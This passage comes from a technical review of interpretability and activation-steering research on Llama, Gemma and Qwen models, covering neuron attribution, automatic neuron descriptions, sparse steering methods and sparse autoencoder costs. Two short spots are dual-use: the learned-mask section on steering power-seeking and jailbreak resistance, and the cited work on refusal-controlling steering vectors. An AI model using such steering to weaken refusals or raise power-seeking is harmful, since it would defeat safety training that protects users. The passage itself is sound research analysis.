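S* has the same value as S on the prompt, so the forward pass is unchanged. The backward pass, however, treats three quantities as constants, frozen at the values they took on this prompt:

- the size by which RMSNorm divides the residual stream;
- the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones;
- part of the MLP's nonlinearity. In Llama, σ(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, and RelP freezes that number.

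After this, the only nonlinear step left is the product of gate and up in each MLP, which would receive double credit. If the gate factor is 3 and the up factor is 2, the activation is 6. The gradient is 2 for the gate and 3 for the up factor, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in all. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, because otherwise a path through ten MLPs would get 1,024 times the credit it should. The halving keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer, so a neuron's credit can be read as its share of S.

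RelP freezes the attention weights, so its attribution scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where later layers attend.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. RelP's estimates were consistently closer to the patching results than those from plain gradients. The gap was largest in GPT-2 Large, where the scores for MLP outputs had a correlation with patching of 0.006 under plain gradients and 0.956 under RelP. They also tested RelP on a very small model, Pythia 70M, where it found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

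The comparison with patching summed scores across each block's output, so it didn't test single neurons. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on large components, using a public benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. There it only matched a plain-gradient method on average (both had an error of 0.08). For single neurons, the main evidence is the subject–verb agreement test, on which RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients did.

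Attribution can also score the links between neurons in a circuit. For the link from neuron s to a later neuron t, Arora and colleagues multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t's activation with respect to that of s. They block the gradient from passing through the MLPs in between, so the score covers only the direct effect. On subject–verb agreement, they started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 links to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

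### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues used RelP to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the Dallas question described earlier, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the word "Texas" isn't in the question. Anthropic researchers had already traced the same question in one of the company's Claude models, using transcoders that span several layers.

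There was no contrasting prompt, so the researchers set a′ to zero. They defined S as the sum of the five highest logits for the next token and kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of S. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Steering changed the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
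| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

To steer a group, they multiplied the original activation of each neuron in it by the same factor α, chosen between −4 and 4. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, this adds (α − 1)aw to the residual stream. A factor of 0 removes the neuron's contribution, while a factor of −4 reverses it and makes it four times as large, which may be well outside the neuron's normal range.

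Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group was the clearest success. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one, which is expected if these neurons represent the intermediate result and a later step looks up its capital.

The choice of S may help explain why the "state" group scored highly but didn't change the answer. S adds up five logits, so a neuron that raises all five equally gets a high score without affecting which is largest. A score based on the gap between "Austin" and a rival answer would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing the rival in advance. The word "state" may also be unnecessary here, since "capital" and "Dallas" already point to Austin.

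Arora and colleagues call it striking that their six groups match the ones found in Claude, but the match would be stronger evidence if they hadn't known what to look for. The Anthropic study had already supplied the categories, and they chose 23 of 257 neurons because the descriptions were meaningful. Some of the labels also fit loosely. According to their descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The steering results are better evidence than the match, because steering could have failed to change the model's answer, as it did for the "state" group.

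The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand before drawing any circuits. These neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read but incomplete, because they still contribute to the output. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system called ADAG to automate more of the work.

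### A single neuron for "say a capital"

Arora and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group more systematically, using all 50 questions in their dataset. This neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, matters when its activation is negative. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

Researchers multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. For most questions, steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The change presumably comes from reducing the activation, since the neuron normally makes the capital more likely.

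This effect is much stronger than the one Niu and colleagues saw in BERT, and it didn't need extreme values, because a factor of 0 only removes what the neuron was adding. The wrong answer also supports the idea that the model reaches the capital by way of the state, since the state's name appears nowhere in the question and the model must have worked it out.

The neuron has the same effect for other states, so it seems to determine what kind of answer the model gives. It doesn't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. This fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLP neurons hold patterns of expression. A single neuron can therefore be an effective switch between two answers the model already has available, but that doesn't show it can make the model give a third answer, such as Rome.

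### Where neuron descriptions come from

Arora and colleagues could sort neurons into groups only because every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already had a written description. The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made it cheaper and applied it to Llama for about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model.

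They first ran Llama on a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and collected the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. Each neuron got two sets of excerpts and two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative. For instance, one neuron activates positively for eastern places and negatively for the Pacific Northwest.

A language model called the explainer then wrote 25 descriptions for each side of each neuron, each based on 10 to 20 excerpts with the most strongly activating tokens marked. To choose among them, the researchers trained a second model, the simulator, to predict from a description how active the neuron would be at each token of a new excerpt, on a scale from 0 to 10. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the highest-scoring description goes into the database.

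One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to have many candidate descriptions. Its top excerpts included the words "OBTAIN A FREE COPY", some Russian text and an Italian sentence about black holes. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The explainer evidently treated "stab" as part of "stable" in the first description and identified the letter pattern in the second.

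The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, while descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons scored 0.55. But 20 of the 25 excerpts used for scoring are those that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other five are random, so a good score shows that a description fits the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes have more ordinary activations, on text that their descriptions may not cover. This is a serious problem for circuit tracing, which selects neurons by attribution and interprets them using these descriptions.

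Like SAE feature labels, the descriptions also leave out what a neuron does to the output. Niu and colleagues cite a check of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, in which even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect when researchers intervened on the neurons.

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for every digit. One neuron in layer 21 contributes almost only when the answer ends in 1. Its score is higher for a random sum ending in 1 than for a random other sum 99.9% of the time. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers from 2 to 9, and found almost none except for division by 2 and 5, which are factors of 10.

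According to its description, the layer 21 neuron responds to the word "and" before lists. The neuron for answers ending in 7 has a somewhat better description, which mentions the format of years such as 2017. Someone searching the database for arithmetic would probably have missed both. The researchers found them because they already knew the answers to the sums and could compare the attribution scores with the digits.

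## How small sets of neurons are chosen for their effect

The neuron that tracks sums ending in 1 might be useful for steering Llama's arithmetic, even though its description mentions only the word "and". Several recent methods search for a small set of activations that, when changed together, make the model behave as the experimenter wants. These methods don't require a description of what each activation represents.

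Instead of MLP neurons, these methods mostly steer coordinates of an attention head's output, of an MLP's output or of the residual stream.

### Distributed Sparse Interventions

A language model that can do a task may still not do it if the prompt doesn't indicate that the user wants it. Given only the word "loved", Llama is unlikely to reply in French, but after ten English words with their French translations it can answer "aimé". In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same answer without the examples by adding fixed amounts to a few activations at the last token of the prompt.

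Their neurons are attention-head output coordinates. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them (28 layers, 24 heads per layer, 128 coordinates per head), Gemma 3 4B has 69,632 and Qwen 3 8B has 147,456. The method, called DSI, chooses n of them in four steps:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts that include ten examples of the task and 100 that include none. For each neuron i, subtract its average activation without examples from its average with them. The difference is Δᵢ.
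2. Estimate how much adding Δᵢ would raise the logit of the right answer when there are no examples: eᵢ = gᵢ × Δᵢ, where gᵢ is the average gradient of that logit with respect to the neuron's activation.
3. Keep the n neurons with the largest eᵢ. Give each a scaling factor sᵢ of 1 and every other neuron a factor of 0. The intervention adds sᵢΔᵢ to each neuron.
4. Run the model with this intervention, compute how the loss would respond to a small change in every sᵢ, adjust the factors accordingly, and set all but the n largest back to zero. Repeat up to 50 times.

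Step 2 uses a modified gradient much like RelP's, but where attention weights multiply values, DSI halves the gradient instead of freezing the weights. DSI's estimates therefore include some of a neuron's effect on where later layers attend.

In step 4, a neuron outside the set has a factor of zero but still a gradient, so it can enter the set and replace another neuron. The loss is the negative log probability of the right answer. Ernst and colleagues chose this over the raw logit because an intervention can raise many logits together, which increases the right answer's logit without making that answer more likely. They also repeat the search from ten starting points, since a single run can get stuck with a mediocre set.

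### Why the first ranking is not enough

To test how reliable step 2 is, Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons, out of 86,016, with the highest estimated effects on English–French translation in Llama 3.2 3B and steered a random sample of them one at a time. Some lowered the logit of the right answer instead of raising it. For others, the logit didn't rise in proportion to the steering strength. When the researchers steered two neurons in different layers together, they got the best result with a different strength for each, so they would have missed it if they had used one scaling factor for the whole set.

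A small example from the same paper shows where interactions come from. Suppose a network computes x² by making two copies of x and multiplying them. When x is 1, the output is 1. Adding 1 to x before the copying raises the output to 4, a gain of 3. Adding 1 to just one of the copies raises it to 2, a gain of 1. Making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, a gain of 5, more than the two separate gains combined.

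Gradients at the starting point predict a gain of 2 from changing x and 1 from changing the copy, or 3 in total. If the experimenter changes the copy, then recomputes the gradient before changing x, the predicted gain from x rises to 3 and the total to 4. That total is still too low, but the new gradient takes account of the interaction. Transformers multiply activations in every attention block and every gated MLP, so this kind of interaction should be common.

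Refinement also changes which neurons are in the set, and many of the final neurons weren't among the n ranked highest at the start. The refined interventions weren't consistently stronger in total, so greater strength alone doesn't explain their success.

The same approach can choose SAE features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) approximates the distance between the steered model's outputs and a target dataset as

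tᵀz + ½zᵀQz

where z lists the strengths of the features, t their separate first-order effects, and Q the effects of changing them in pairs, along with each feature's own curvature. For a chosen set S, the best strengths are −Q_SS⁻¹t_S. If two features each have an entry of −1 in t and 1 on the diagonal of Q, each would have a best strength of 1 alone. If the entry of Q that links them is 0.8, they largely do the same job, and the best strength falls to 0.56 each. DSI avoids computing such a matrix, which would have billions of entries for Llama's head coordinates, by taking new gradients after each step.

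### Results on twelve tasks

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on six "abstractive" tasks, where the answer isn't in the prompt (such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense), and six "extractive" tasks, where it is (such as picking the fruit from a list that also contains two animals). They measured accuracy on up to 200 new prompts per task, scoring only the first token of the answer.

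Their main comparison was with function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes a function vector as the sum of the activations of the attention heads that matter most for a task, added at the last token of a prompt without examples. Ernst and colleagues used one set of heads for all tasks and tried adding the vector at different layers.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama, abstractive | Llama, extractive | Qwen, abstractive | Qwen, extractive | Gemma, abstractive | Gemma, extractive |
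|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 57 | 63 | 33 | 43 | – | – |
| 64 neurons, ordinary gradient, no refinement | 65 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 74 | 78 |
| 64 neurons, modified gradient, no refinement | 66 | 73 | 53 | 65 | 72 | 74 |
| 64 neurons, full DSI | 89 | 98 | 87 | 98 | 86 | 96 |

With 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available, full DSI averaged 86% to 98%, and its worst result on any single task was 70%. Using as many neurons as the width of the residual stream (2,560 to 4,096) raised the averages by at most three percentage points. In Qwen, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough.

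Refinement accounts for much of this success. It added 14 to 34 points with 64 neurons, and less with the larger sets, where a few bad choices presumably matter less. The evidence for the modified gradient is weaker. Ernst and colleagues write that both components contributed consistently, but without refinement the modified gradient helped in three of the six columns and hurt in the other three. They didn't test refinement starting from the ordinary gradient, so the modified gradient may not be necessary.

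The comparison with function vectors gives DSI an advantage, because DSI is fitted to the right answers while a function vector is an untrained average. Even the unrefined neuron sets depend on the right answers, which are used to compute the gradient and tune the scaling factor. A dense vector trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. The comparison on these twelve tasks also has no SAE baseline, so it doesn't show whether neurons steer better than SAE features.

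The Gemma 3 results have no function-vector baseline because the model applies an extra normalisation after each attention block. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* also reports failing to get function vectors to work on Gemma 3. DSI intervenes before the extra normalisation and fits its intervention strengths with it in place.

Ernst and colleagues also limited DSI to a single layer, a third of the way through each model. This made small sets considerably less effective, but sets of 64 or more worked about as well in one layer as across many.

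### The 81 shared neurons

Ernst and colleagues then used DSI to bring concepts into longer answers. For each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 AxBench concepts, all drawn from labels of SAE features, and fitted an intervention for each concept. They now computed the loss over every token of 72 example texts containing the concept, and applied the intervention at every token except the start-of-text token.

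On the 9B model, they examined sets of 256 neurons for 150 text concepts where steering had worked well. Eighty-one neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, although the concepts ranged from punctuation to religion. A random set of 256 would contain any given neuron well under 1% of the time. On average, these 81 neurons made up at least a quarter of each set.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that these neurons support shared processes that coordinate how the model expresses a concept in text. This is plausible because most of the selected neurons are in the model's later layers, and earlier work on function vectors found attention heads that matter for many tasks.

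The example texts offer another explanation. For all 150 concepts, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the model being steered wrote the negative ones, so the two groups always differ in author as well as in concept. The loss also rewards anything that makes GPT-4o-mini's text more likely. Neurons that make Gemma phrase or format its answers like GPT-4o-mini would therefore lower the loss for every concept, and DSI would keep selecting them. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a similar problem with steering vectors made from average differences, which pick up spurious signals from the examples. The paper proposes using SAE feature explanations to find and subtract these signals.

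Ernst and colleagues also grouped concepts by how many neurons their sets shared, and most of the resulting clusters make sense. For example, one contains musical instruments, food and social gatherings, but another combines security, real estate, past-tense verbs and hadron physics. The sensible clusters are evidence that some neurons are specific to their concepts. They are little evidence about the 81 neurons, because a neuron in nearly every set hardly affects which sets are most alike.

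Both explanations may be partly right, and both give reason to expect off-target changes. If the 81 neurons help produce text of all kinds, altering them could affect any part of an answer. If they reflect GPT-4o-mini's style, every intervention changes the style along with the concept. The AxBench scores might not reveal this, because GPT-4o-mini is also the judge and may not penalize its own style. Steering with the 81 neurons alone would show what they do. Another test would be to have one model write both groups of examples and check whether the same neurons are still selected. Ernst and colleagues report neither experiment.

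### AUSteer

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) choose coordinates without gradients. Their method, AUSteer, has separate versions for attention-head outputs and MLP outputs. They call each coordinate and the weights that multiply it an atomic unit.

They first steered one coordinate at a time in a single attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model got 70.5% right, and steering all 128 coordinates of the head with a method called SADI raised this to 73.7%. Some coordinates lowered accuracy when steered alone, while coordinate 84 raised it to 74.5%. That lead over SADI is small, and coordinate 84 was the best of 32 tried, so luck may explain some of the lead. The more important finding is the wide variation between coordinates, which also appeared in other heads and in MLP outputs.

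To choose coordinates, AUSteer uses up to 1,000 pairs of texts, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. It subtracts each coordinate's value for the wrong text from its value for the correct one, a difference Feng and colleagues call "activation momentum". The coordinate's score is the larger of r⁺, the fraction of pairs in which this difference is positive, and r⁻, the fraction in which it is negative.

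The score depends only on the direction of each difference, not its size. A coordinate that is 0.1 higher for the correct text in 95 of 100 pairs scores 0.95. One that is 10 higher in 60 pairs and 1 lower in the other 40 scores 0.60, despite a much larger average difference. Ignoring size makes scores comparable between layers, even though activations tend to grow with depth.

A high score shows that a coordinate correlates with correct answers, but not that changing it makes them more likely. Feng and colleagues argue that changing the coordinate does have a causal effect, because the output changes by approximately the momentum times a gradient. But they never measure the gradient, which could be close to zero. They test the effect on the output later, when they try different numbers of coordinates and steering strengths on each task and keep the best combination.

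AUSteer then multiplies each chosen coordinate rather than adding a fixed amount:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

Here γᵢ is α·r⁺ if the coordinate is usually higher for correct texts and −α·r⁻ otherwise. The strength α is the same for the whole set. The change therefore depends on xᵢ, which varies with the input, and on how reliably the coordinate separates the pairs.

Feng and colleagues write that this multiplication preserves the activation's sign, but that is true only when γᵢ is above −1. The values of α they settled on range from 8 to 100, so a coordinate with a negative γᵢ has its sign reversed and becomes several times larger in magnitude. Multiplication can also move an activation in the wrong direction. If a coordinate is usually −1 for correct answers and −2 for wrong ones, γᵢ is positive, and multiplying makes a value of −2 even more negative. The good results suggest that this doesn't happen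 often enough to ruin the method.

With at most 100 coordinates, the better version of AUSteer had the highest average accuracy on five reasoning and arithmetic tasks in all three main models. It raised the average from 56.0% to 61.3% for Llama 2, from 78.2% to 84.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 78.6% to 83.2% for Qwen 3 8B. SADI reached 59.5%, 82.1% and 80.8% on the same models, in that order. Choosing AUSteer's settings on only 100 examples still gave 61.0% for Llama, so the gains there don't depend on an exhaustive search.

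The Gemma experiments include one of the few direct comparisons with an SAE method, STA, which builds a residual-stream vector from selected SAE features. STA averaged 81.9% and AUSteer 84.0%. More than half of that gap comes from COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, on which STA scored 91.6% and AUSteer 97.6%. STA was ahead by less than a tenth of a point on reducing toxic text, and human raters scored its writing higher for quality (4.4 against 4.3 out of 5). These results are modest evidence for AUSteer on tasks with a short correct answer and little evidence either way on open-ended writing.

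In Gemma, steering random coordinates instead of the ones AUSteer chose lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points, almost to the unsteered level. Choosing coordinates by the size of the activation difference, as SADI does, lowered it by only 0.8 points. AUSteer's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which coordinates it steers, but counting directions is only slightly better than SADI's simpler way of choosing them.

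Adding more coordinates lowered performance. On COPA, Llama 2 scored 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates, 77.2% with 200, and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering.

Feng and colleagues also found that different tasks had very few coordinates in common, unlike the concepts in DSI. For the reasoning tasks, their paired texts share a question and differ only in the answer, so there is no consistent difference in authorship between them. This is weak support for the idea that DSI's shared neurons come partly from its examples, since the sets are smaller and seven unlike tasks are less likely to overlap than 150 concepts in ordinary prose.

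### Learned masks

A third way to choose coordinates is to train the choice together with the steering vector. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, did this at one layer of the residual stream in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. At that layer, the stream becomes

h + α(m ⊙ v)

where v is the steering vector, m is a mask with one entry per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Training adjusts v and m to make preferred responses more likely than dispreferred ones, while a penalty on the size of m pushes its entries towards zero. The penalty strengthens or weakens during training to reach a target fraction of zeros. Afterwards, each entry becomes 0 or 1.

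Doan and colleagues applied this to power-seeking, wealth-seeking, hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). They report 97–100% of a dense vector's effect with 10–30% of the coordinates. Their ablation on power-seeking doesn't support the smaller figures, because about a third of the coordinates remained whatever the target. With targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros, the trained masks had 66%, 68% and 68%. For hallucination and jailbreaks, more than 40% of the coordinates remained. AUSteer's sets are far sparser, with at most 100 coordinates.

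The 97% also overstates the mask's effect because it compares total scores rather than changes due to steering. On a scale from 1 to 4, power-seeking reached 2.87 with the mask and 2.94 with the dense vector. The unsteered score must be near 2, since weak steering in opposite directions gave 1.8 and 2.2. Measured from 2, the mask still kept about 93% of the dense vector's effect.

Doan and colleagues also offer evidence that the mask finds the coordinates that transmit the behaviour, but a mask unrelated to power-seeking would give much the same result. They steered at layer 15 and measured how much each coordinate changed at layer 16. A mask covering 26.7% of coordinates accounted for 94.3% of the change. The residual stream carries whatever is added at layer 15 straight on to layer 16, so the masked coordinates changed most because they were the ones the researchers had changed.

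### What a working set leaves unexplained

Coordinate 84 in Feng and colleagues' experiment shows how a set of neurons can raise accuracy without explaining much about the model. On a question whose answer was "yes", steering it made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If it does this on every question, it could raise accuracy just by correcting a tendency to say "no" too often, without helping the model understand the questions. Someone who saw only the accuracy couldn't tell this correction from better understanding.

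There can also be more than one working set. DSI found sets of 64 neurons in a single layer that worked about as well as others spread across many layers. At most one of these can be the mechanism the model normally uses for the task, and it may be neither. Putting ten examples in the prompt changes a great many activations, while DSI searches for a few changes that are enough to produce the same answer.

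The choice of units is also a problem, since an attention head's coordinates aren't a privileged basis and the model would work the same in a rotated one. If DSI could find equally good sets of 64 coordinates after a random rotation, its success would show that a few well-chosen directions are enough to steer the model, but not that the original coordinates are special. Ernst and colleagues don't report this test.

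Some evidence suggests that individual coordinates matter, at least in the residual stream. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, removed 85–96% of the coordinates from vectors that control refusal and kept most of the effect. Vectors trained by different methods also shared some of their important coordinates, which would be unlikely if the choice were arbitrary. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) likewise finds that a few coordinates account for most of one such vector, and that steering with a similar number of its smallest coordinates fails.

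Even if the coordinates are special, choosing neurons by their effect doesn't show what they represent. An accurate description of a neuron gives some idea of what else might change on a new kind of prompt. If a set was chosen only because it worked, the experimenter has to find those other changes by testing.

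## What each method costs to prepare and to run

DSI must repeat its search for every new concept, while most of the work of steering with an SAE comes before anyone chooses a concept. Comparing them therefore means separating the work of preparing the model once, labelling its units, preparing each concept, and generating each token.

### Training a dictionary

An SAE learns from a very large sample of activations. Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on ordinary training text, saved the activations to disk, and trained each SAE in Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 TiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once.

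The computing needed for one dictionary follows from its size. With 131,072 features and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, the encoder and decoder have about 470 million weights each, or 940 million together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass), and dictionaries of this size got 8 billion tokens:

6 × 940 million × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

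Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training took about 24 hours.

Gemma 2 9B has about ten times as many weights as this dictionary, and Google trained it on 8 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as for the dictionary. Training the dictionary therefore took about one ten-thousandth of the model's training compute. Gemma Scope as a whole took much more compute because it contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. That is less than 0.01% per SAE, which agrees with the estimate above.

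The estimate leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. Running Gemma 2 9B up to its middle layer uses about 4.2 billion weights, at two operations per weight per token, so 8 billion tokens take another 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a single SAE therefore takes less compute than running the model to produce its activations. A project that trains many SAEs can use the same run for all of them, since one pass over the text produces activations for every layer.

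Training compute grows faster than dictionary size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, so the formula above can't give the total compute. But they found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token also grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, and doubling the dictionary size about triples it. Stopping before convergence saves compute, and this may have happened with Gemma Scope. Its million-feature dictionaries were trained on four times as many tokens as its 16,000-feature ones, compared with about 15 times as many under OpenAI's rule.

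Some of this computing can be wasted, because many features in a large dictionary stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features stopped activating when they did nothing to prevent it, and they reduced the figure to 7% in their largest SAE. They also found that bigger language models need bigger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

An SAE is trained for one site in one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new set of SAEs. For Gemma 3, Google trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

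Preparing SAEs for a new version of a model takes less work if existing ones can be adapted. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) took the base models' SAEs and fine-tuned them on the instruction-tuned models' answers to user prompts. The paper cites earlier evidence that most features survive the change from base to instruction-tuned model.

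Neurons need no equivalent step, because they are part of the model. After a model update, the old neurons may no longer work, but a researcher can repeat the search for each concept straight away.

### Labelling features and neurons

Choi and colleagues paid $0.046 per neuron for automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons. At that price, labelling 131,072 SAE features would cost about $6,000, labelling the roughly 600,000 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B about $28,000, and labelling the more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope about $1.4 million. The estimates for features may be too high, because Choi and colleagues described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, while SAE features are never negative and need only one description.

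Labelling an SAE's features can cost far more than training the SAE. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. Producing the activations and training the 131,072-feature SAE would take about 78 hours and cost about $230, if the researcher trains on the activations as the model produces them instead of storing them.

Checking the labels properly would add to the cost. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on the word stop" gets a high score if most of the test texts activate the feature. To expose the mistake, a tester has to check many other texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, and Gao and colleagues call this extremely expensive when GPT-4 has to predict each activation. They used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of short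 word patterns with wildcards, but it can't express more abstract descriptions. They also warn that overly broad labels become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

Steering doesn't always require a complete set of labels. For most of the forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment, from matching features with tags to testing them by steering, in under 24 hours on one H100 machine. The experiment produced 50 labelled features per forum. DSI and attribution don't use labels, although a researcher may want descriptions afterwards to understand what the search found.

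### Preparing one concept

For neurons, most of the work comes at this stage. The table lists the examples and compute each search used for one task or concept.

| Method | Examples | Computing for the search |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 300 contrasting pairs | 300 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | 300 contrasting pairs | 3,000 backward passes |
| DSI, one-word answers | 100 prompts with worked examples, 100 without | up to 50,000 forward and backward passes, plus retries |
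| DSI, concepts in longer text | 72 texts with the concept, 72 without | up to 4,320 forward and backward passes, plus retries |

The figures for RelP and integrated gradients come from Arora and colleagues' work on subject–verb agreement. Attribution can also compare each activation with zero, which removes the need for contrasting pairs.

The 50,000 passes for one-word answers come from multiplying 50 steps by ten starting points by 100 prompts without worked examples. For longer text, Ernst and colleagues use only 30 steps and two starting points to save computing. At each step, a line search retries with a smaller step size, up to 20 times, if the result doesn't improve enough. In the worst case, these retries would multiply the work about twentyfold. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that DSI needs more computing than steering methods without repeated refinement.

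Finding an SAE feature can be as simple as searching a list of labels, but the experimenter still has to choose a steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, generated 20 answers at each strength, and had GPT-4o rate the resulting 400 answers. Neuron methods also need tuning. Ernst and colleagues used five instructions to set the strength of each intervention, and DSI's optimisation had already set the relative strengths of the neurons.

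### When a dictionary pays for itself

One dictionary can be reused for every concept it contains, while DSI needs a separate neuron set for each concept. How many concepts it takes for the dictionary to become cheaper depends mainly on who pays for it.

Suppose a researcher wants to steer Gemma 2 9B and has to train the SAE. With the activations included, it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Assume that DSI uses 72 texts of 150 tokens each, 30 steps and two starting points. A forward and backward pass takes about four operations per weight per token, because DSI doesn't need gradients for the weights themselves. Each concept then costs

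4 × 9.2 billion × 150 × 72 × 30 × 2 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

and the dictionary becomes cheaper after about 4,600 concepts. If every step used all 20 retries and each retry cost as much as a step, this would happen after about 220. The 500 concepts that Ernst and colleagues tested on each model lie between the two. These estimates assume that both methods steer equally well, that tuning the strength costs the same for each, and that the researcher finds features by comparing their activations on example texts, which takes very little computing.

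If the researcher labelled the entire dictionary, the SAE and its labels would cost about $6,300 at the prices above, compared with $0.05 to $1.05 for each DSI search. The dictionary would then become cheaper than searching only after between 6,000 and 125,000 concepts. It has only 131,072 features, many of which may be useless for steering, so at the upper end of that range it might never become cheaper.

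The dictionary can't realistically take less compute than attribution. Scoring every neuron in Gemma 2 9B with RelP, using 300 pairs of ten-token sentences, would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. The dictionary would have to serve more than 600,000 concepts to take as little compute per concept. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DSI and SAEs, though, because high attribution scores alone don't guarantee that a set of neurons steers well.

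The comparison reverses if someone else has already trained the dictionary. With Gemma Scope, a feature takes less compute than a DSI search, even for the first concept. However, Google trained the dictionaries and chose which layers to cover. Gemma Scope includes only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 3, every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, but the million-feature versions exist at only four layers of each model. Researchers whose model has no public dictionary have to train their own, which helps explain why so much SAE steering research uses Gemma.

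### Computing per generated token

A simple implementation of clamping runs the whole SAE at every token. The SAE's 940 million weights add about 1.9 billion operations to the 18.5 billion that Gemma 2 9B already needs, an increase of 10%.

Steering code that restores the reconstruction error can skip almost all of this work, because the edit depends only on the feature's current value and its decoder direction. If the SAE uses ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) or JumpReLU (the learned threshold in Gemma Scope), the code can compute the current value by taking one dot product with the feature's encoder vector, adding an offset and applying the threshold. It then adds the right multiple of the decoder direction to the stream. These steps take about 14,000 operations, less than a millionth of the model's own computation, and the rest of the dictionary doesn't have to be in memory.

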